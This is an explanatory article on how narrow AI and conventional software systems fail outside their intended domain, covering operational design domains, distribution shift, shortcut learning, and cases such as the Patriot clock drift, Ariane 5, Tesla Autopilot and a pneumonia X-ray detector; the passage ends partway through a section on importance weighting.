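# How narrow AI systems fail outside their intended domain, and how such failures are classified

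## Narrow systems and their intended domains

Designers build a narrow AI system for a single task, or a few closely related tasks, with a goal they fix in advance. Programs that forecast electricity demand, rank posts on a social network, execute trades or search a police database for a face are all narrow. A system's *intended domain* is the set of inputs, conditions, users and decisions its designers made it for. A system used outside that domain can cause harm even when its software runs exactly as written. People who study these failures have no settled way to classify them and disagree about where the fault lies.

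The field's standard vocabulary supports most of this definition. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", and narrow AI as the type that focuses on defined tasks. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) allows a narrow system "one specific task or a few very similar tasks". Narrow systems can be complex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which concerns general-purpose AI, excludes self-driving cars because they are narrow, though they are intricate machines. A system that works in one subject is not necessarily narrow, since the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts a model as general-purpose if it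 can do a wide range of distinct tasks within structural biology alone.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) rejects the definition by tasks and instead defines narrowness as the degree to which a system depends on human re-tuning. By this definition, most foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses) are narrow. A modern language model can translate, summarise and write code, but people must re-prompt or retrain it whenever its surroundings change in a way that matters. The proposal rightly separates the range of tasks a system can do from its ability to adjust to new conditions. But it classes nearly every system in use as narrow, and it omits the feature that matters most for a load forecaster or a face search, which is that somebody chose one job for the system and could have written down where that job ends. *Toward Comprehensive Risk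 Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) recommends that developers of general models write down such limits for each use they intend.

Four invented systems, each of a familiar type, show what a goal, a set of inputs and an intended domain amount to in practice.

| System | Goal | Inputs | Intended domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster | Predict a region's electricity demand for each hour of the next day, with the smallest average error | Weather forecast, calendar, recent demand | One region's grid, from −15 to 40 °C, on any day except public holidays, which staff forecast by hand; scheduling power stations for the next day |
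| Recommender | Order posts so that users click, watch and come back | The user's past clicks and viewing times, features of each post, the behaviour of similar users | Adults on one network choosing among entertainment posts |
| Trade-execution program | Sell or buy a large block of shares within a day while moving the price as little as possible | Size of the order, current prices, volume of trading | Normal trading hours in a market with many active buyers and sellers |
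| Police face search | Return the database photographs most similar to a submitted picture | A picture of an unknown person, a database of custody photographs | Clear frontal photographs, trained examiners, and leads for further inquiry rather than proof of identity |

The recommender's goal differs from what its owners want. They want to show people posts worth their time, but they can only count clicks and viewing times. A measurable target that stands in for the real aim is called a *proxy goal*, and it tracks that aim only under some conditions.

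### Three boundaries that need not coincide

A system has at least three boundaries, set by the conditions its designers specified, the data the model learned from, and the range of inputs on which the model is accurate. People often speak as though there were only one, with good performance on one side and bad on the other.

An *operational design domain* (ODD) is an intended domain written down as explicit operating conditions. The term comes from automated driving. ISO 34501, as quoted in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), defines the ODD as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reports that the European Union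 Aviation Safety Agency has a similar definition covering any AI-based system, and adds that an ODD is always an approximation of real conditions.

An approximate ODD leaves some conditions unmentioned, and convention determines whether they count as part of the domain. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a format for writing ODDs. A restrictive ODD excludes any condition it does not mention, while a permissive one includes it. Suppose the load forecaster's ODD does not mention solar eclipses, which cut the output of rooftop panels for an hour or two and so raise demand on the grid. An eclipse day would fall outside the ODD if it is restrictive, but if it is permissive, the utility has promised a good forecast for that day.

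A system's training data also limits where it works. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one unlike the training data, whether or not it lies inside the ODD. It is hard to say how different an input must be to count as OOD. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an image classifier tested on pictures at increasing levels of brightness. The classifier got 93.7 percent of the original pictures right, then 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent as the brightness rose. After the first increase, the pictures already differ from the training data but the classifier still gets most of them right, so any OOD cutoff on this scale is a choice.

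People who rely on a system mostly want to know whether its answer is right. Guérin and colleagues therefore define a third region, the *model scope*, as the set of inputs on which a particular model *f* gives the correct answer:

D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here X is the set of all possible inputs and Ω(x) is the true answer for input x. A load forecast is never exactly right, so a forecaster needs the looser condition |f(x) − Ω(x)| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest error that the grid's operators can absorb. The scope is specific to one model, so retraining the forecaster changes its scope but not the ODD. Nobody can map the scope completely in advance, because that would require knowing the true answer for every possible input.

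The load forecaster shows how the ODD, the training distribution and the model scope can differ. Suppose its training data cover five years in which the temperature never passed 35 °C, and the operators can absorb an error of 3 percent. A weekday at 38 °C is then inside the ODD, which runs to 40 °C, but out-of-distribution. If demand keeps rising with temperature as it did between 30 and 35 °C, the forecast will be good and the day will still fall within the model scope. If most air conditioners are already running at full power by 35 °C, demand levels off and the forecast will be too high. An error above 3 percent would put the day outside the model scope.

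New Year's Day is the reverse case. The ODD excludes it as a public holiday, but the training data contain five examples, so the model may predict it well. The Monday after the clocks go back is an ordinary autumn day that falls inside the ODD and has several precedents in the data. The forecaster still predicts the evening peak an hour late because it relies on the previous week's pattern.

Such mismatches occur in real projects. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Their ODD required, among other things, that the aircraft be within three nautical miles of the runway and tilted no more than ten degrees to either side. Of the 12,212 training pictures in the dataset they used, 7,868 (about 64 percent) met the limits on position and attitude.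 They discarded the rest and built a separate runtime monitor for each of the three boundaries. A team that skipped the comparison would have trained on thousands of pictures taken outside the intended conditions, and might have counted them as evidence about the intended conditions.

### How systems leave their domain

A system can end up outside its intended domain in five ways. The examples are invented.

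1. The world changes. Thousands of households replace gas boilers with heat pumps, and on the next cold night demand rises far above what the same temperature used to bring.
2. A user supplies unsuitable input. A detective who has no photograph of a suspect submits a pencil sketch to the face search, which returns twenty candidates as usual.
3. A developer reuses the system elsewhere. A company licenses the recommender for a dieting forum, where the posts that hold attention longest are about extreme fasting.
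4. Connected systems change. An exchange begins to include cancelled trades in its volume figures, and the execution program, which sells in proportion to volume, now sells at twice the intended pace.
5. People use the output for a different decision. The utility's planners take the forecaster's next-day figures, scale them up, and choose the site of a substation that will open in ten years.

Several of these produce *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The substation case can occur without any such shift. The forecaster's inputs that day are all ordinary, so checking them would reveal nothing wrong, and the forecast itself may be excellent.

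### Fault, error and failure

Engineers had terms for how computer systems go wrong well before machine learning became common in them. The usual reference is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines a *failure* as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and an error can disappear before it causes a failure, for instance when the program overwrites the bad value. A failure acts as an external fault on any system that receives the service, where it can lead to further errors and failures.

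A *software-induced failure* is a harmful error caused by a defect in code, configuration or deployment. For example, a programmer updating the load forecaster might mix up two columns of the weather table, so that the program reads wind speed as temperature. The incorrect line of code is the fault, the wrong temperature in memory is the error, and the failure occurs when a forecast that is much too low reaches the control room. The operators then schedule too few power stations. This can happen in mild weather, well within the intended domain, and it stops when someone corrects the line.

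Now suppose the code is sound and the temperature reaches 43 °C, three degrees above the limit in the ODD. The model extends its curve past anything in its data, the estimate comes out too low, and the operators again schedule too few power stations. From the control room the two days look the same. But this is an *out-of-scope failure*: the harm arises because people used the system outside its intended domain, and a programmer could read the code all night without finding a line that departs from its specification. To prevent a repeat, the utility has to restrict the forecaster's use, extend the model, or add a check that refuses such days. (The "scope" in the name is the intended domain, not the model scope. The Monday after the clocks go back belongs to neither class, since the forecaster was inside its domain and its code had no defect. It was simply wrong.)

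An out-of-scope failure may still have a fault behind it. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what people intend a system to do, not against its written specification. A forecaster can therefore meet its specification and still fail, in which case the specification was at fault. They also count it as a fault when a specification omits something from its description of the environment of use. An external fault, they argue, usually does harm only where a *vulnerability*, an internal fault, lets it in. On the hot day, the temperature came from outside, but the program also had nothing to stop it from forecasting at 43 °C. Several links in the chain could therefore be the fault, and how to classify them is disputed. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable".

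How much warning people get depends on how abruptly performance declines. *Brittleness* is a sudden, steep loss of performance once conditions pass some limit, whereas a system that degrades gracefully loses accuracy gradually. If a forecasting system's error grows from 2 percent at 35 °C to 4 percent at 38 °C and 6 percent at 41 °C, its operators have time to become suspicious. If the error stays at 2 percent up to 39 °C and jumps to 15 percent at 40 °C, they have no such warning, and the system's good record just below the limit makes matters worse because people rely on that record to judge it.

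Average accuracy can hide brittleness. In the brightness example, the image classifier's accuracy fell over several steps, but the label for each picture it stopped recognising changed abruptly from right to wrong. A wrong output can also look the same as a right one. The face search returns its twenty candidates in the same format for a sketch as for a photograph, and Dario and colleagues note that neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong. In dependability terms, these are unsignalled failures because the user receives no warning.

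A fault is whatever someone judges or hypothesises to be the cause, so two careful people can accept the same account of a bad forecast or a wrongful arrest and still name different faults. Four views are common. One is that the fault is an unenforced boundary, because the designers never wrote down where the system should stop or nobody built anything to stop it there. A second is that the fault lies in the learned model, which picked up patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. A third is that it lies in the interaction of systems, which may cause harm together even when each does its own job properly. A fourth is that it lies with the people who sell a system for work it cannot do and those who trust it with that work.

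## The view that the boundary was never written down or enforced

To a safety engineer, most out-of-scope failures look much alike. A system worked under one set of conditions, people moved it to another, and nobody had a list of the original conditions to compare with the new ones. The remedy is to write the operating conditions down, check them again at every reuse, and stop the system when they no longer hold. On this view, the quality of the model matters less, because even a mediocre forecaster does little harm if it runs only where somebody has shown that it works.

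Engineers often illustrate the point with two accidents from the 1990s. Both involved conventional software with no learned component.

### Patriot at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A nearby battery of Patriots, a mobile air-defence system, was meant to intercept such missiles but did not engage this one. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

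The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the program had to turn that count into seconds, which meant multiplying it by 0.1 in registers only 24 bits long. In binary, 0.1 has no finite expansion, much as 1/3 has none in decimal. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), gives the stored value as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. Each tick therefore lost roughly 0.000000095 seconds. Over 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks, the loss comes to

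3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds.

After detecting an object, the radar searched for it again only inside a small predicted region called the range gate. A timing error moved the gate away from the target by an amount proportional to the target's speed. The last column below applies GAO's clock errors to an aircraft at 1,500 miles per hour, about the fastest target the designers planned for.

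| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift for a Scud, from GAO (metres) | Shift for the aircraft (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 46 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 230 |

(GAO's distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour it quotes elsewhere, the last shift would be about 575 metres, still far too much.)

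The designers built the Patriot to shoot at aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe and to move after a few hours to avoid detection. Under those conditions the gate drifted by a few metres. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in fixed positions, faced targets more than twice as fast, and ran for days. GAO reports that a battery lost the ability to track a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous running, and the one at Dhahran had been on for over 100 hours.

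The Army could have calculated this limit two weeks before the attack. On February 11, the office responsible for the Patriot's software received Israeli recordings in which the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Its officials told GAO that tracking fails at 50 percent, and since the shift grows in proportion to time, the limit is 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. They did not calculate this at the time. On February 21, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26. An order to restart every eight hours would have kept the gate on the Scud, although, as Skeel notes, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

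Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, which hardly matters. According to Skeel, the errors stopped cancelling because programmers adapting the system to fast missiles added a more accurate conversion routine but failed to call it everywhere it was needed. The program then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one. Skeel gives no source for this part of his account. If he is right, an ordinary bug was central to this textbook case of an exceeded domain. But programmers introduced the bug while adapting the system to the new domain, and it did little harm in the first hours after a restart. A written limit on running time would have contained it even if no one had found it, which supports the safety engineers' view.

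### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had carried over the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement, almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One of its routines aligned the instruments before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the crew could quickly resume an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature. The Board presumes that the project kept it because people thought it unwise to change software that worked.

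The routine calculated a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after ignition, the number exceeded that limit, the conversion raised an error, and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned so sharply that it disintegrated.

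The engineers found seven variables at risk of overflow but protected only four, to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This reasoning held for Ariane 4. The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the problem. The Board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation", a list of the restrictions that follow from how it was built. It told the project to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about its input values and check each one against the restrictions on use.

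Conventional software and learned models share this kind of implicit assumption. The alignment routine behaved the same way on the new rocket as on the old one, and it had a hidden limit that nobody had reason to notice until the conditions changed. A load forecaster trained on summers below 35 °C may have a hidden limit too. But nobody can find that limit by inspecting the forecaster's parameters, whereas an engineer who thinks to check a 16-bit conversion can work out its limit from the number format. A written boundary is therefore more useful for a learned model, and harder to get right.

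Ariane 5 also shows the danger of relying on a system to shut down when it detects an error. The software detected its own error and shut the processor down, as its specification required, and the Board judged that this shutdown "finally proved fatal". A rocket in flight cannot recalculate its orientation from scratch. The designers had random hardware failures in mind and included an identical spare, which protects well against those failures but shares every wrong assumption in the design. A system that stops at its boundary needs a *fallback*, such as a simpler controller, a safe state or a human who can take over. The Board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

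### Specifying the conditions today

An ODD is now the usual way to write such limits down, and the hard part is deciding which conditions belong in it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, use the example of a car that parks itself after its driver has got out. They list what the car must be able to do, such as detect an obstacle, and the environmental conditions each ability depends on, such as weather, sun angle and illumination. They then take a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace back the events that could lead to it. This yields conditions a sensor can measure, each with a unit and a range.

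The table below uses their bands, but the limits in the last column are invented to show what a finished specification might look like.

| Condition | Bands | Car may operate when |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient light (lux) | Twilight below 10.8; very dark day 10.8 to 107.5; sunlight above | 10.8 lux or more |
| Rain (cm per hour) | Light below 0.25; moderate to 0.77; heavy above | Below 0.77 |
| Fog (visibility in metres) | Five grades, divided at 1,610, 805, 244 and 60 | 244 or more |
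| Snow (visibility in kilometres) | Light from 1; moderate 0.5 to 1; heavy below | 1 or more |
| Speed (km per hour) | Low below 31; medium to 60; high above | Below 31 |

The bands range from bright sun to fog with visibility below 60 metres, and they exclude nothing until someone specifies in the last column which ones the car must avoid.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose refining such limits with a decision tree, an algorithm that learns if-then rules, trained on simulated drives. The rules they published give good reason for human review. In certain light and fog, one rule excludes every speed above 43.79 km per hour from the domain, but the next allows speeds above 56.64 km per hour if the rain stays below a set rate.

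A specification of this kind works as a safeguard only if something, usually a runtime monitor, measures the conditions during use and switches to a fallback when they no longer hold.

### Malfunction and insufficiency

The car industry has separate standards for systems that malfunction and systems that work as designed but meet conditions they can't handle. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which an electronic system departs from its intended behaviour because a component fails or the hardware or software contains an error. The standard is based on the assumption that the intended behaviour is safe. That is a poor assumption for a car that has to perceive the road, since every part can work as designed while the camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun.

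ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers that second kind of hazard, which comes from *functional insufficiencies*. These are omissions in the specification or shortfalls in the system's performance. An insufficiency leads to harm when the car meets a *triggering condition*, here the low sun. ISO says these hazards are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

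The conditions that can trigger a hazard include *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, so a maker must plan for it. ISO's examples of user problems are a driver who stops paying attention while the car steers itself and one who thinks a function is on when it is off. The standard's published scope excludes what ISO calls feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, such as sabotaging the attention check.

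ISO admits that a functional insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, the term it also uses for software bugs, but defends having a separate standard because the remedies differ. A programmer can correct a bug, whereas the options for an insufficiency include modifying the system, restricting the function, handing control to someone else and designing against misuse. Restricting the function is the same remedy the safety engineers use. However, ISO's category is broader than out-of-scope failure because it can also include failures inside the intended domain, such as the load forecaster's poor forecasts on the Monday after the clocks go back.

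### Tesla Autopilot

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a highway in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Tesla instructed owners to use the steering function only on limited-access highways, where traffic does not cross, but the car did not enforce this boundary, so drivers could switch the function on elsewhere.

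In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that makers of driver-assistance systems add safeguards to restrict them to the conditions they were designed for, and find better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged. The Board investigates accidents but cannot compel manufacturers to act. Tesla later told the Board that such limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where conditions are suitable. This claim is the main point in dispute. If Tesla is right, the boundary did have an enforcer in the driver.

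The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can press for recalls, closed its own investigation of the Florida crash without identifying a defect trend, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed. A second, much larger investigation did find a pattern. Up to August 2023, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, and found avoidable collisions with hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. InsideEVs reports that 467 crashes remained for the analysis of trends, including frontal collisions in which an attentive driver would have had adequate time to respond. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* also reports 49 serious injuries, and 78 incidents in which the driver had at least five seconds to react but neither braked nor steered clear.

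These figures mostly concern a different operating condition, an attentive driver, and do not count crashes on the wrong kind of road. Blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads might have prevented the 2016 crash, but it would not help a driver who stops watching on a suitable highway. Tesla checked for attention indirectly, by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. According to InsideEVs, people could satisfy the check in older models by jamming an orange into the wheel. In ISO's terms, defeating the check this way is feature abuse, while inattention is foreseeable misuse.

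On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall of all its models with any version of Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla stated that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and described a remedy that would make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which mode the car is in. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for how much the system let them do. A maker can address that problem by supervising the driver more closely or by limiting what the system allows. NHTSA closed the case in April 2024 and, as The Washington Times (2024) reported, announced a new investigation into the effect of the recall.

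In 2019 a Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The driver had his foot on the accelerator and was reaching for his phone. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways and chosen not to block it on other roads. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and two thirds to the driver, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict partly supports the safety engineers' view.

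### Intended purpose in EU law

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) defines the intended domain in law as a system's *intended purpose*, the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". Evidence of that purpose includes instructions, technical documentation, sales material and promotional statements, so a provider that writes a narrow manual but advertises broader uses may have widened the system's intended domain. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in the electricity supply, must assess the risks of both the intended use and such misuse. Organisations that deploy these systems must follow the provider's instructions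 and assign people to oversee the systems.

The Act also assigns responsibility after some kinds of reuse. If an employer ranks job applicants with a recommender built to rank entertainment posts, the change of purpose makes the system high-risk, and the employer legally becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original developer no longer counts as the provider of that system but must cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the product into a high-risk system. A company also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose for which a high-risk system has already been assessed.

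The rule does not cover new uses that are harmful but not high-risk. A firm that licenses the recommender for a dieting forum has changed its purpose just as much, but the Act does not list dieting forums among its high-risk uses, so the rule does not apply to the firm. The high-risk duties also do not apply to anyone yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

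### Domains that nobody can fully specify

All of this assumes that somebody can specify the conditions. Engineers train a network to find runways in photographs because they cannot write down what a runway looks like in every light and from every angle. Dario and colleagues favour monitoring a system's ODD, but they also say that in most cases people turn to machine learning because they lack an operational domain they can specify well. This is a serious objection because, taken strictly, it means that safety engineers can apply their remedy only where machine learning was unnecessary.

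The reply is that one can limit the use of a system without describing its inputs. Dario and colleagues could not list every acceptable picture of a runway, but they could require the aircraft to be within three nautical miles of it. Other examples are a limit of twenty hours of running time and a rule that a police face search accepts photographs but not sketches. Such limits are easy to apply and would have prevented much harm, but they are coarse, and checking them does not help when a model fails inside the boundary.

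Another reply is to have the data draw the boundary. In January 2026 researchers at the German Aerospace Center proposed such a method in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Each recorded operating condition xᵢ becomes an anchor with a bell-shaped score αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine into

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

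so a new condition x scores high if it lies close to any anchor, or moderately close to several. It counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. The researchers set ζ with records they had held back, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of conditions like those already recorded. If they know of conditions that must stay outside, the algorithm narrows the nearest bells until those points score low enough.

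The method was tested on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain was known, using 622,110 anchors for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal. Over 99 percent of the test conditions it accepted lay inside the true domain, compared with 79 percent of all test conditions for the vertical part and 74 percent for the horizontal. But with the threshold set to exclude a tenth of familiar conditions, it recognised only 59 percent of the test conditions inside the vertical domain and 46 percent of those inside the horizontal. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of either domain.

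A boundary like this is cautious, but it rules out much legitimate work. The safety engineers asked where operation is safe, whereas the researchers acknowledge that the derived domain shows only where data are dense, and that any unsafe condition in the records stays inside it. Applied to the load forecaster, this boundary would probably admit New Year's Day and reject a weekday at 38 °C, the reverse of the utility's own ODD.

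A person still has to decide what the system is for, and often can, even when the inputs are hard to describe. No list of features will separate the posts that help a dieter from those that harm her, but the recommender's owner could have limited the licence to "adults choosing among entertainment posts" and refused the forum. The safety engineers' approach helps much less with the Monday after the clocks go back, because any sensible specification would have included that day.

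## The view that the fault lies in what the model learned

Neither a written boundary nor a review of the code would have caught the load forecaster's late evening peak on the Monday after the clocks go back. A machine-learning researcher would look for the cause in the training. To train a model *f*, an algorithm adjusts its parameters until the average error on past examples is as small as possible:

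minimise (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(x_n), y_n)]

Here xᵢ is the forecaster's input on day i, yᵢ is the demand that followed, and ℓ measures the size of the error. Copying demand from the same weekday of the previous week works very well by this standard, because only five of the 1,826 days in five years are the troublesome Mondays. If the forecaster is off by 2 percent on ordinary days and by 10 percent on those Mondays, its average error is 2.02 percent. Reducing the Monday error to 2 percent would lower the average to 2.00 percent, too small a gain to affect training much.

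The researchers claim that, in general, a model learns whatever predicts well in its training data, including patterns that merely happened to accompany the right answer in that data. They call reliance on such patterns *shortcut learning*. A model that has learned a shortcut has the fault from its first day in use. An ODD can at best keep it away from the conditions that would reveal the fault.

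### A pneumonia detector and its hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested for such a shortcut by deliberately varying the one they suspected. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120, of which 1.2 percent were labelled as pneumonia, Mount Sinai in New York supplied 42,396 (34.2 percent) and Indiana supplied 3,807 (1.0 percent). They trained networks on NIH X-rays, on Mount Sinai X-rays and on both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

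The table gives each network's *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen picture with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
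| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scores 0.931 on the pooled test X-rays, but only 0.733 on those from NIH and 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai. The pooled score is higher because it includes comparisons between X-rays from different hospitals. Most of these are easy because Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia X-rays in the two collections. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays at all, scores 0.861.

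To test whether the networks exploited this difference, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 percent and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
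| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on pictures from the hospitals it was trained on, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. The apparent decline in Indiana is much less certain than the gap between the two columns, because only 39 of the Indiana pictures showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals around the five Indiana figures overlap.

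A separate network, trained to name the hospital, correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH pictures and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of a picture were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Training and using a network at a single hospital would not remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards without error, and among patients X-rayed with portable machines, pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent, against 32.8 percent in the emergency department). The researchers learned only later, from looking through the pictures, that the two departments used machines from different makers and that one set of pictures had its colours inverted.

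The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, though the differences are uncertain with so few cases. The results therefore don't show that training on both hospitals made the network worse, but it would have been wrong to expect an AUC of 0.931 in Indiana.

If developers know the shortcut, they can train the model not to use it. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), the suspected shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, which hospitals often choose according to whether the patient can stand. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict such a feature from the first network's output, and the first is penalised when the prediction is correct. A pneumonia detector trained this way did better at outside hospitals than a standard one. But developers first have to suspect the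 right feature, and the inverted colours at Mount Sinai went unnoticed until the researchers looked for them.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let p(x, y) be the probability that input x occurs with true answer y in the training data, and let q(x, y) be the same probability when the system is in use. Distribution shift means that p and q differ. Researchers distinguish three cases by what stays the same.

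In *covariate shift* the inputs change but their relation to the answer does not:

q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x).

In a run of hot summers, for example, the forecaster has to handle more days above 35 °C than before, but demand on a 36 °C day is the same as it always was.

In *label shift* the answers become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same:

q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y).

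Suppose pneumonia looks identical at Mount Sinai and NIH and differs only in frequency. A well-calibrated model from Mount Sinai gives an X-ray a 50 percent chance of showing pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds at NIH are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two base rates, each also expressed as odds:

1 × (0.012/0.988) ÷ (0.342/0.658) ≈ 0.023.

The same picture therefore has only about a 2.3 percent chance of showing pneumonia at NIH. Anyone who knows both base rates can make this correction without retraining the model.

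In *concept shift* the relation itself changes:

q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x).

Heat pumps raise electricity demand on a −5 °C winter evening above the level recorded in the training data for evenings that cold. Correcting for how often cold evenings occur would not help, because the old records understate demand on each of them.

Real cases usually involve more than one kind of difference. Most of Mount Sinai's pictures came from portable machines used on very ill inpatients, whereas all of Indiana's came from outpatients, so the inputs differed as well as the base rates. Mount Sinai's labels also followed a looser standard, which counted a picture as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Two identical pictures could therefore be labelled differently at different hospitals.

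### Reweighting old data

Covariate shift has a standard remedy called *importance weighting*, which makes old data resemble new data by counting some examples more heavily. The quantity of interest is the average error in use, but the labelled examples come from training. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) connects the two:

average error in use = Σ q(x) p(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y)
= Σ p(x) p(y | x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ(f(x), y)

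The sums run over all inputs and answers. The first line holds if q(y | x) = p(y | x), and the second is an average over the training data in which each example has weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Estimating the weights requires inputs from the new conditions but no answers.

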